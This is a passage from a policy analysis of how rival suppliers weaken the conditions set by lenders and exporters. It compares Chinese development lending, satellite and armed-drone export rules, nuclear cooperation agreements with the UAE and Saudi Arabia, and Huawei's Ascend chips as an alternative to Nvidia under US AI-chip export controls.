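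These histories show how a rival lender can matter, but not how often it does. Writers on China in Africa return to Angola and the Congo because the sums were large and the disputes were public. A borrower that mentioned China in a meeting, got nothing for it and signed the World Bank's terms would leave little record.

### The rival's own terms

A rival supplier may impose its own conditions, and Ghana's loans from China had many. In 2011, the government accepted a $3 billion loan from the China Development Bank to build oil and gas infrastructure. At least 60% of the contracts had to go to Chinese companies, and Ghana agreed to sell 13,000 barrels of oil a day to a Chinese state firm. The loan was entirely at commercial rates, although early reports described it as aid. As the oil price fell, the bank reportedly asked for 2,000 more barrels a day. Ghana cancelled half the loan, saying it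 had been misled and the credit was too expensive.

For its Bui dam, Ghana took a cheap Chinese loan of $292 million and a commercial one of $306 million. As security, it put the proceeds of cocoa bean sales to a Chinese company and 85% of the income from the dam's electricity into an account at China's Exim Bank. This gave the lender first claim on the money without requiring Ghana to change its policies. World Bank policy conditions, by contrast, give the Bank no such claim on a borrower's exports.

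Chinese finance is usually more expensive as well. Between 2000 and 2017, according to Blair and colleagues, China provided about 11 times as much on commercial or near-commercial terms as in grants and cheap loans. For the older donors the proportions were nearly reversed. China also keeps its loan terms secret. In AidData's experiment, secrecy reduced support for a project by ten percentage points, and tied contracts reduced it by seven. In the bargaining formula, such terms lower B, the value of the rival's offer, so the older lender can keep heavier conditions than the size of Chinese lending would suggest.

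Some borrowers changed their minds after seeing the terms. By 2019, Indonesia and Thailand had temporarily halted Chinese railway projects, Nepal and Pakistan had cancelled dams, and Sierra Leone had dropped an airport. All of them continued to accept Chinese money for other purposes. Senior officials in Asia and the Pacific have also said that they hesitate to refuse Chinese finance in case China retaliates, so a government may take a rival's offer for reasons unrelated to the older lender's conditions.

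A rival can also come to resemble the supplier it competes with. China promised "zero tolerance for corruption" in its overseas projects in 2019, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has safeguard rules for the projects it finances. *Towards convergence and cooperation in the global development finance regime* (2015) argued that China and the older donors were already converging, which would make it harder for African governments to play one against the other. The effect depends on which rules the lenders share. If both require environmental safeguards, a borrower cannot avoid them by switching, but it can still avoid a demand for elections that only one of them makes.

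In 2017, Swedlund saw little sign that Chinese investment in Africa was slowing, but Chinese lending has since fallen from its peak. If Chinese money weakened the older lenders' conditions, those conditions should now be regaining force, especially for infrastructure, where China competed most directly. They should recover less in countries that can rely on oil revenue or the bond market instead.

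## Satellites, armed drones and nuclear reactors

Controlled technology is a closer comparison for AI chips than development lending is, because advanced technology is harder to replace than a loan. Only a few companies build communications satellites, large armed drones or nuclear reactors, and a new competitor needs years to catch up. Buyers wait a long time for delivery and then depend on the maker for parts, repairs or fuel. AI chips are also scarce, and they tie the buyer to their maker's software.

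These features should help a supplier keep its conditions, because they make rivals less attractive and leave the supplier something to withhold after delivery. But a condition on technology can create a new rival, because a foreign company that loses access to a component may learn to make it.

The comparison has limits. A reactor can run for 60 years, while a chip is outdated within a few years, so a data-centre operator soon has another chance to change supplier. Chips are also much easier to smuggle than satellites because dealers trade them by the thousand.

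### Satellites

In the late 1990s, critics accused American satellite makers of giving China information that helped its missile programme. Many people disputed the accusation, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported, but Congress had already passed a law in 1998 that reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The State Department took over licensing from the Commerce Department in March 1999, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Companies had to register, in effect, as arms dealers even to sell a satellite to Canada, according to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*.

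ITAR also applies to American parts after they are exported. If a French satellite contains even one controlled American component, its maker needs US permission to sell it to another country. European companies already built good satellites, and some began to design them without those components. In 2012, FlightGlobal reported that several foreign makers were advertising "ITAR-free" satellites.

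The Space Review found that Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to US export rules since the change and had switched to European ones. They may have had little choice, since the State Department would probably have refused the licences.

For other buyers, the evidence is mainly the American share of the market, and estimates of that share differ widely. A column in the trade magazine Via Satellite (2000) gave an early warning. The smallest estimated fall comes from a study cited by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The largest comes from an aerospace trade association, whose figures appear in Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York.

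| Source | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | Contracts for geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| CSIS | Satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) |
| Freethink | Orders for communications satellites | About 80% (late 1990s) | About 50% (2000) |
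| Issue Number One | All satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

Figures for a single year are unreliable, because operators order so few large satellites that a few orders can move the share by many points. Via Satellite and Freethink differ by 12 points for 2000, perhaps because Via Satellite counted only the first seven months. The trade association also put its members' losses at $20.8 billion a year. That figure can hardly refer to satellites alone, since worldwide revenue from making them was under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite.

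All five sources report a large fall, but the export rules were not the only cause. The Space Review gives them a significant part of the blame, while Via Satellite (2008) also points to American companies' habit of sending work overseas. The market shares would be more informative if they separated foreign buyers from American ones, because only foreign purchases needed an export licence.

By December 2000, some of the strongest supporters of the new rules admitted that Congress might have gone too far, according to the Los Angeles Times. Relaxing the rules still took more than a decade. The president normally decides which items count as munitions, but Congress had put satellites on the list by law, which it did for no other category of equipment, according to FlightGlobal. Such a law makes a condition more believable, because officials cannot quietly drop it, but it also slows any effort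 to relax it when a rival appears.

The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that many satellites could safely leave the munitions list. Congress returned the decision to the president in early 2013, and most commercial communications satellites went back to Commerce Department licensing in 2014. The change removed much of the burden on friendly buyers but did not extend to China, so the security condition that had prompted the law remained in place.

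The European makers stayed in the market when the rules changed. William Reinsch, who ran US export controls in the 1990s, had already warned in Via Satellite (2011) that market share had been "permanently lost".

Some of the competing satellites were less independent of American suppliers than they seemed. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, sold satellites to Chinese operators as ITAR-free. The State Department then accused Aeroflex, an American electronics supplier, of exporting controlled components without licences. Some of those components had gone into Thales Alenia's satellites. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty in 2013, and Thales Alenia gave up its ITAR-free line, so buyers who had counted on it had a weaker alternative to American suppliers than they thought.

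### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement that the G7 governments set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It also covers drones. Category I includes any system that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members have a strong presumption against exporting these systems. The American Reaper drone is in this category, and for years the United States let only Britain buy armed ones. Approved buyers also had to accept limits on how they used the drones.

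China is not a member, although it says it follows the regime's original guidelines. Its main export models, the CH-4 and the Wing Loong, carry less than 500 kg, so the presumption against Category I exports would not have stopped most of its sales even if it had joined. Both drones were less capable than the Reaper but much cheaper, and China attached few restrictions to their use.

Several American partners acquired armed drones from China. Jordan bought CH-4s after the United States turned down its request for an unarmed version of the Predator drone. The other partners included Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the UAE.

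Some of these drones were hard to keep flying. In 2019, the US Defense Department's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one fully usable CH-4 out of more than ten. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. In the bargaining formula, poor maintenance lowers the value of the rival's product after delivery, and a buyer comparing prices could easily overlook that loss.

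Turkey also failed to get armed drones from the United States and then became another supplier. It belongs to the MTCR, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so the regime's strictest rule does not apply. In 2020, Canada stopped supplying the TB2's camera because Azerbaijan had used the drone against Armenian forces. Turkey switched to a domestic camera and kept exporting the TB2, so Canada lost its leverage once the substitute was ready.

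The United States relaxed its policy in several steps. In 2015, it began to consider armed drone exports case by case, with conditions on how buyers used them. In 2018, it let manufacturers sell armed drones directly instead of only through the US government. In 2020, it decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as if they were outside Category I, which removed the presumption against selling the Reaper. In January 2025, the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to close partners. That September, the Trump administration began to review large drones much as it reviews crewed aircraft.

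The American decision to loosen drone export rules in 2018 was linked fairly directly to Chinese competition. When the White House announced the policy, its trade adviser Peter Navarro complained about Chinese copies of American drones on Middle Eastern runways. American manufacturers also wanted more sales and would have pressed for easier rules even without Chinese competition, though perhaps with less success.

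Easier export rules did not remove the conditions in each contract. In 2020, the US government approved 18 armed drones for the UAE as part of a $23 billion package that included F-35 fighters. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, citing "sovereign operational restrictions" among its reasons. It already had Chinese drones, but no other supplier was offering it a close substitute for the F-35. This suggests that a buyer may refuse a condition it finds too burdensome even when it has no good alternative.

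When the United States refused to sell a buyer armed drones and the buyer turned to China, the refusal still kept American drone technology from the buyer. But it did little to prevent unlawful air strikes, because the buyer could carry out the same strikes with a Chinese drone and fewer restrictions.

### Reactors for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Before American companies can sell a country a reactor, US law requires a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In 2009, the UAE accepted stricter terms than any earlier partner. It agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, since both processes can produce bomb material as well as reactor fuel. It also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license exports. The protocol gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access, including to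 sites the government has not declared.

President Obama called the ban the first such obligation in an agreement of this type, in a letter printed with the US-UAE text (White House, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009). If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can end cooperation and demand its equipment back.

The UAE probably gave up little by accepting the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, the UAE had already published a policy in spring 2008 that renounced enrichment and relied on imported fuel. The policy may have been a bid for American help, since the two governments signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation that April. Either way, the UAE's acceptance is weak evidence that the United States could have imposed the ban on an unwilling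 buyer.

The UAE then bought four reactors from the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), and South Korea's export bank promised $10 billion in financing. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the* (2010) explains that the Korean reactor derives from an American design, so US export controls still applied to it. KEPCO was therefore not a rival supplier in this report's sense. The design's American owner, Westinghouse, later sued the Korean companies, arguing that they needed its help to comply with US rules on sharing nuclear technology. A US court dismissed the case, as World Nuclear News' *US court dismisses Westinghouse case against Korea* reports.

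KEPCO's subsidiary KHNP later settled with Westinghouse. Asia Business Daily's *KHNP Admits Limits to Independent Exports* (2025) quotes a KHNP executive as admitting that the settlement keeps the company from entering the European market independently. He named Saudi Arabia among the markets still open to it.

For more than a decade, Saudi Arabia resisted the terms the UAE had accepted. It wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium and refused an Additional Protocol. It also had other possible suppliers. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the US–Saudi agreement, Saudi Arabia sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Saudi Arabia has long said it could work with China or Russia instead of the United States, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi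 Arabia* (2026).

The United States gave way gradually. In 2023, according to press reports that Just Security cites, it offered to build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans would run and control. The Biden administration's plan still included the Additional Protocol, but the agreement the two countries signed in July 2026 does not. The agreement gives inspectors extra access only at sites where the United States and Saudi Arabia work together.

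The agreement also allows the two governments, after a two-year joint study, to agree in writing to enrich uranium to 5%, the usual level for reactor fuel. After another study they may go up to 20%, by which point most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the first study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may still pursue it after ten years, alone or with another partner.

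The Chinese and Russian bids were probably not the main reason for these concessions. Saudi Arabia had been talking to other suppliers for years while the United States insisted on the Additional Protocol, and Washington dropped the demand after a change of government. The Arms Control Association points out that neither China nor Russia has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Rosatom, the Russian state company, likes to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, so it would lose business if a customer made its own fuel.

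These companies were competing to sell reactors, while the dispute with the United States was mostly about uranium enrichment. Their bids still helped Saudi Arabia, because it could have bought a Chinese reactor without promising the United States never to enrich. An offer of a ready-made enrichment plant would have helped more.

The United States also asked for new things in return. A joint declaration in November 2025 named American companies as Saudi Arabia's "partners of choice", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to a list of qualified suppliers, which favours American companies but can include others if both governments consent. A day after announcing the agreement, President Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, although the text contains no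 such condition.

The United States therefore still had leverage, but it used it more to seek sales and diplomatic gains than to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Its leverage would seem to have collapsed if only the safeguards were counted. It may not get the sales. The United States completed a nuclear agreement with India in 2008 after similar promises of business, but the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since.

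The administration sent the Saudi agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association and AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026). It takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which would need a two-thirds majority to survive a veto. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) said the agreement was expected to come into force later that month. The analysis added that the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could still make the agreement hard to carry out. Trump's demand about Israel is still unresolved because Saudi Arabia first wants a clear path to a Palestinian state.

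The concession could also spread to the UAE. Under its agreement, if the UAE asks, the United States must discuss matching any better terms that another country in the Middle East gets. The UAE could then try to escape its enrichment ban without finding a rival supplier of its own.

### When suppliers agree on common terms

Suppliers can keep a condition effective by all imposing it. In the earlier example, where a buyer valued two offers at 100 and 60, the first supplier could impose a burden of up to 40 if its rival had no such condition. If the rival adopts the same condition, the buyer can't avoid it by switching, and the first supplier can impose a burden of up to 100 before the buyer prefers to go without.

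Such an agreement is hard to sustain because each supplier can profit by breaking it. If the common condition lowers the value of each offer to the buyer by 50, the first supplier's offer falls from 100 to 50 and the rival's from 60 to 10. If the rival then drops the condition, its offer is worth 60 again and it wins the sale.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. It now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its guidelines discourage exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 2011, they have also called on members to export it only to countries that have an Additional Protocol or, until they do, other appropriate safeguards agreed with the IAEA.

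The guidelines are not binding, but they have had some effect. They may be one reason why China and Russia have not sold enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, although Rosatom's interest in selling fuel would also explain Russia's restraint. The two explanations support each other, since suppliers can follow shared guidelines more easily when breaking them would bring little profit.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have made exceptions to its rules when they had a strong reason to. China joined in 2004 and later built more reactors for Pakistan, which does not accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China said an earlier agreement covered the new reactors, but several members disputed this. In 2008, the group exempted India from the same safeguards requirement after the United States pressed for it. American companies gained no reactor sales in India, while Russia built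 more reactors there.

The Arms Control Association says the Saudi agreement would be another exception. The United States could reply that the agreement has its own safeguards, which the IAEA will carry out once its board approves them. But if other suppliers see the agreement as a breach, they will have less reason to hold back.

Countries outside the group did not have to follow its rules. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea helped Syria build a reactor. Common terms can therefore fail even when every major exporter keeps them, because a buyer determined to get a bomb needs only one willing supplier. A country that wants reliable electricity has fewer suppliers to choose from, because almost no one outside the group can build and service a power reactor.

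Many members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, lend to foreign buyers of their companies' goods. The OECD Arrangement on export credits is meant to stop these governments from competing through cheap loans. In 1978, they agreed on minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods, and buyers generally had to pay at least 15% of the price themselves. The Arrangement is not itself legally binding, but participants must notify one another before offering exceptional terms. Under these rules, a buyer choosing between American and French aircraft or power stations would not get a much better loan from either government.

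The Arrangement held fairly well while its participants supplied most official export credit. China, which never joined, became one of the largest providers in the 2000s, and by the mid-2010s the rules covered only a minority of such lending worldwide. Russia, which also stayed outside, lent Bangladesh about 90% of the cost of the country's first nuclear power plant, with almost three decades to repay. The Arrangement then allowed participants at most 18 years for nuclear projects.

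Participants responded by trying to match, recruit and imitate their rivals. The rules let them match a non-participant's terms, and in 2011 the US Export-Import Bank used this right to support an American bid against a Chinese one to sell locomotives to Pakistan. In 2012, the United States and China started talks on rules that would cover both countries, but negotiators suspended the talks in 2020 without an agreement. In 2023, the participants kept common limits on repayment periods but lengthened them, to as much as 22 years for nuclear power and some other low-carbon projects.

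The agreements on nuclear exports and export credit had different prospects partly because of what they restrict. Nuclear suppliers share a fear that more countries will get nuclear weapons, so even commercial rivals have a reason to keep the rules. A country that offers cheap export credit mainly hurts its competitors, so China had little reason to give up that advantage.

### The test of foreign availability

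American export law has a formal test for when a rival has made a control pointless. Under BIS regulations, "foreign availability" exists when a source outside the United States can in fact supply an item of comparable quality, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. A company can submit evidence and ask BIS to investigate. If BIS finds that the item is available abroad, it must normally lift the control or approve the licence.

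The president can keep the control for national security reasons while American diplomats try to persuade the other supplier's government to adopt it too. These negotiations may last up to 18 months. Under the law, an agreement between suppliers is therefore the main alternative to giving up the control.

The foreign availability test has changed policy at least twice in computing. In 1989, the Commerce Department lifted controls on a class of ordinary personal computers, over the Defense Department's objections, because buyers in the Soviet bloc could get similar machines elsewhere. In 2015, BIS found that a Chinese company was making chip-etching machines comparable to controlled American ones, and the control ended. From 2022, the United States again restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, under new rules with a broader purpose. A finding of foreign availability can therefore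 remove one control without preventing another on similar goods.

The test covers only certain national security controls that BIS administers, not munitions controls. Once Congress had reclassified satellites as munitions, their makers could not use European competition as legal grounds for relief.

The legal test for foreign availability is also stricter than the bargaining formula. A rival's chip could fail the test because it is slower, scarcer and harder to program than Nvidia's, but still be good enough that an operator would refuse some conditions it would otherwise have accepted. Conditions on chips can therefore lose force long before foreign availability exists in law, and Huawei might weaken them without making enough chips to meet the test.

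## What rival chip makers can supply

AMD and Google both make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and many newer American companies rent out computing power. A buyer that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another, but US export rules apply to both. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of about 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. The approvals covered AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

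American competitors can undercut the conditions a company sets for itself, but not those the government sets. After Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, AMD could in principle have offered to supply it. Under the November 2026 rule, though, AMD would need the same information about Megaspeed's customers as Nvidia would. Voluntary conditions are much easier to escape. If one American cloud company asks its customers what they are training when the law does not require it to, another can win business by not asking.

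Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, can undercut both kinds of condition. The United States has restricted trade with it since 2019, so BIS has little left to withhold from it, and a data centre that buys Huawei's Ascend chips does not have to satisfy an American exporter about its customers. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips in China. Those that rely on foreign factories now face the November 2026 rule, and Korea JoongAng Daily cites a report that Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, makes most of Huawei's newest chips, so Huawei is the most important rival for a buyer outside China.

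### Performance

The Ascend 950, Huawei's current generation, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory that is easier for Huawei to obtain, and the 950DT has faster memory.

Published comparisons with Nvidia can mislead because Nvidia often quotes speeds that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data, which can double the figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the H200 at 4 petaflops (4,000 trillion operations a second) on 8-bit numbers and concludes that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be half as fast. But according to Nvidia's specification, the H200 reaches 4 petaflops only with zero-skipping. Without it, the H200 reaches about 2, which matches its total processing performance (TPP) score of roughly 16,000 under the export rules (2,000 trillion operations a second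 × 8 bits). The 960DT should therefore equal the H200 in arithmetic speed, though more than three years after Nvidia announced the H200.

The table leaves out zero-skipping. Its figures come from Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI, an American research institute. The 8-bit speed that Tom's Hardware lists for the B300 seems to include zero-skipping, so the table shows half that speed.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
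|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | – | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | About 5 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 22 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |

On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as either of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, based on the ratio of Rubin's speed to the Ascend 950's. But Huawei has moved the launch of its 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If Huawei delivers it on time, the ratio will be closer to nine.

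Huawei is a better alternative for an operator that only wants to run existing models than for a developer that wants to train new ones. When a finished model answers users' questions, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The 950DT calculates at a seventh of the B300's speed, but its memory is half as fast.

Huawei also makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and Huawei's next system is meant to link 8,192. In a system that large, distant chips share connections, so speed depends on the task and on how well the software places related work on nearby chips. Epoch AI considers connecting many chips Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to show how well the largest system works.

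### Price, power and software

Huawei has no public list price for its 950DT chip. Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance per dollar as the 950DT, and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The real price could be well above or below $20,000. Huawei recently raised it by 60%, blaming a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. If $20,000 was the old price, the new one is $32,000, and Nvidia offers 5.4 times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much memory speed per dollar. But Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, or only $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI thinks it will make in 2026. That average includes older and cheaper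 models, but it suggests that $20,000 may be too high.

Electricity adds to the cost, since an operator needs several of Huawei's Ascend chips to do the work of one Nvidia B300. Tom's Hardware expects Huawei's systems to do far less work per watt than Nvidia's and so to attract few buyers who can get American chips, although it gives no figures. The disadvantage would be smaller where power is cheap.

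Switching also means moving from CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to Huawei's CANN, which is much less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Ascend 950 adds hardware that should make it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia's chips. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites people familiar with the work who say DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend. A successful V5 would be the best evidence so far that a leading developer can do without Nvidia.

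In the bargaining formula, weaker performance lowers v, the value of the rival's chips, and unfamiliar software raises s, the cost of switching. But s would be smaller for an operator abroad that only wants to run DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek and Huawei have done much of the work of adapting those models to Huawei's chips.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Hindustan Times's lower figure for 2026, about 750,000, covers only Huawei's latest chip, the 950PR. Epoch AI's 2026 total includes 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 of the older 910C.

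Because Nvidia's chips are also faster, the gap in total computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimates.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, is the main limit on what rival chip makers can supply. US export controls bar the leading Korean and American makers from selling advanced HBM to China. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks before the controls took effect and have smuggled in more since. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that memory from unofficial channels typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT, a Chinese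 memory maker that only recently began producing HBM. Other Chinese chip designers want the same memory, so a new Chinese competitor to Huawei would not necessarily increase the total supply of chips.

Epoch AI's report gives no unit count for 2027, but its inputs allow a rough estimate. The 950s account for about 540,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The other 340,000 come from 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Huawei could not easily repeat that production. On the figures Epoch AI uses, CXMT's monthly HBM capacity rises from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027. With five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, Huawei would have a little over three times as much Chinese HBM for its 2027 chips as for its 2026 ones, enough for about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Another 750,000 950PRs would add 380,000,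 bringing the total to just under 800,000, slightly less than in 2026.

Huawei could exceed this estimate by smuggling more memory or by making more chips that do not need HBM. It could also fall short, because the 960DT calculates twice as fast as the 950DT but needs three times as much memory as the version Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. Even so, the estimate suggests better chips in 2027 may not give Huawei much more computing power to sell.

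Analysts disagree about whether processors are also scarce. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would soon stop limiting Ascend production, with advanced capacity growing from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware still blamed SMIC for the shortage. It cited JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology. A buyer that turns to Huawei at short notice may therefore wait a long time.

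Both shortages come partly from controls on chipmaking machines. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects this to last until at least 2030. Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking processors, and it can import most of the tools for joining the layers because US controls do not cover them. The first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030.

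### Sales outside China

On 17 September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company could not meet demand even in China, so it had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". He also said that Huawei supplied limited volumes to countries where demand was especially strong, although Tom's Hardware took the lack of expansion plans to mean that Huawei would sell its next chips only in China.

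Huawei has kept looking for foreign customers. In June, the head of its Latin American cloud business said it was studying whether to use Ascend 950 chips there, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). Huawei has also pursued business in Malaysia and Egypt. On 30 November, Huawei Cloud started selling overseas customers access to Ascend 950 systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

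Renting out chips in China lets Huawei serve foreign customers without exporting any. A new 950DT data centre in Shantou, in southern China, is meant for customers abroad and cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Even if the whole sum went on chips, it would buy at most 7,500 at Epoch AI's assumed price, equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s. The data centre is a real alternative for a small company, but not for a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips.

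These offers are consistent with Xu's statement. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a campaign, with Beijing's support, to export Chinese AI technology, so Huawei may reserve some chips for foreign customers even while Chinese customers are waiting. Those foreign customers would then be more likely to receive chips than the overall shortage suggests.

### The US warning about Ascend chips

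In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. It argued that the chips probably depended on American design software or machines, which would bring them under the foreign direct product rule, and that nobody had obtained the licence needed to make them for Huawei. US rules forbid anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know was produced or shipped in violation of those rules. BIS at first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, then revised the announcement to warn of risks instead.

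The legal argument is easiest to make for older Ascend chips. Epoch AI says that Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, and that many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, but SMIC has American machines too, so the same reasoning could apply.

The warning adds a possible penalty to the rival's offer. Let r be the chance that the United States punishes the buyer and L the buyer's loss if it does. The value of the rival's offer becomes

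B = q(v − p) − s − rL

In the earlier example with reliable delivery, Huawei's offer was worth 34 to the operator, so the operator would accept conditions costing up to 66. Suppose the operator also has other business worth 200 that depends on American technology, and buying from Huawei creates a 10% chance of losing it. That expected loss of 20 reduces the value of Huawei's offer to 14, so the operator would accept conditions costing up to 86.

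An operator with no other American business has much less to lose. The warning therefore deters companies that want to use both suppliers more than it deters those that have given up on American chips. It can also deter a bank with American customers from lending to a data centre that uses Ascend chips, even if the data centre has no ties to the United States.

BIS is in effect asking buyers not to use a competitor, which protects its other conditions. The threat is more credible while Huawei is short of chips, because a large customer that BIS punished could not move all its business there. Stan (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that Malaysia's government was still considering Huawei's Ascend chips in September 2026, despite the warning.

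### Would strict terms hand markets to Huawei?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and former chief executive, has argued that China should stay reliant on American technology instead of developing chips outside US control. Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become dependent on American technology. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, warned that refusing chips to friendly countries would push them towards Huawei.

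Critics reply that Huawei cannot supply those markets. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued that Huawei's chips are too few and too weak to replace Nvidia's. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, raises a different objection. He told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Hindustan Times) that Beijing has already decided to build or steal the technology, so selling it American chips will not keep it dependent on them.

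For countries outside China, the 2026 figures mostly support McGuire. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei has also raised the chip's price, which it would be unlikely to do if it had chips to spare and were trying to win foreign markets. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it would supply about 0.4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

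Even when chips are scarce across the market, some buyers may still get them. To match 10,000 B300s at 4-bit arithmetic, an operator would need 67,500 Ascend 950s, or about 6% of those Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei could supply one such customer if Beijing considered it important enough, and that customer could credibly threaten to switch to Huawei. Sixteen customers of that size would use up the year's production. An American official facing several governments that all mention Huawei has to guess which one, if any, would get the chips, and may make concessions to more of them than necessary.

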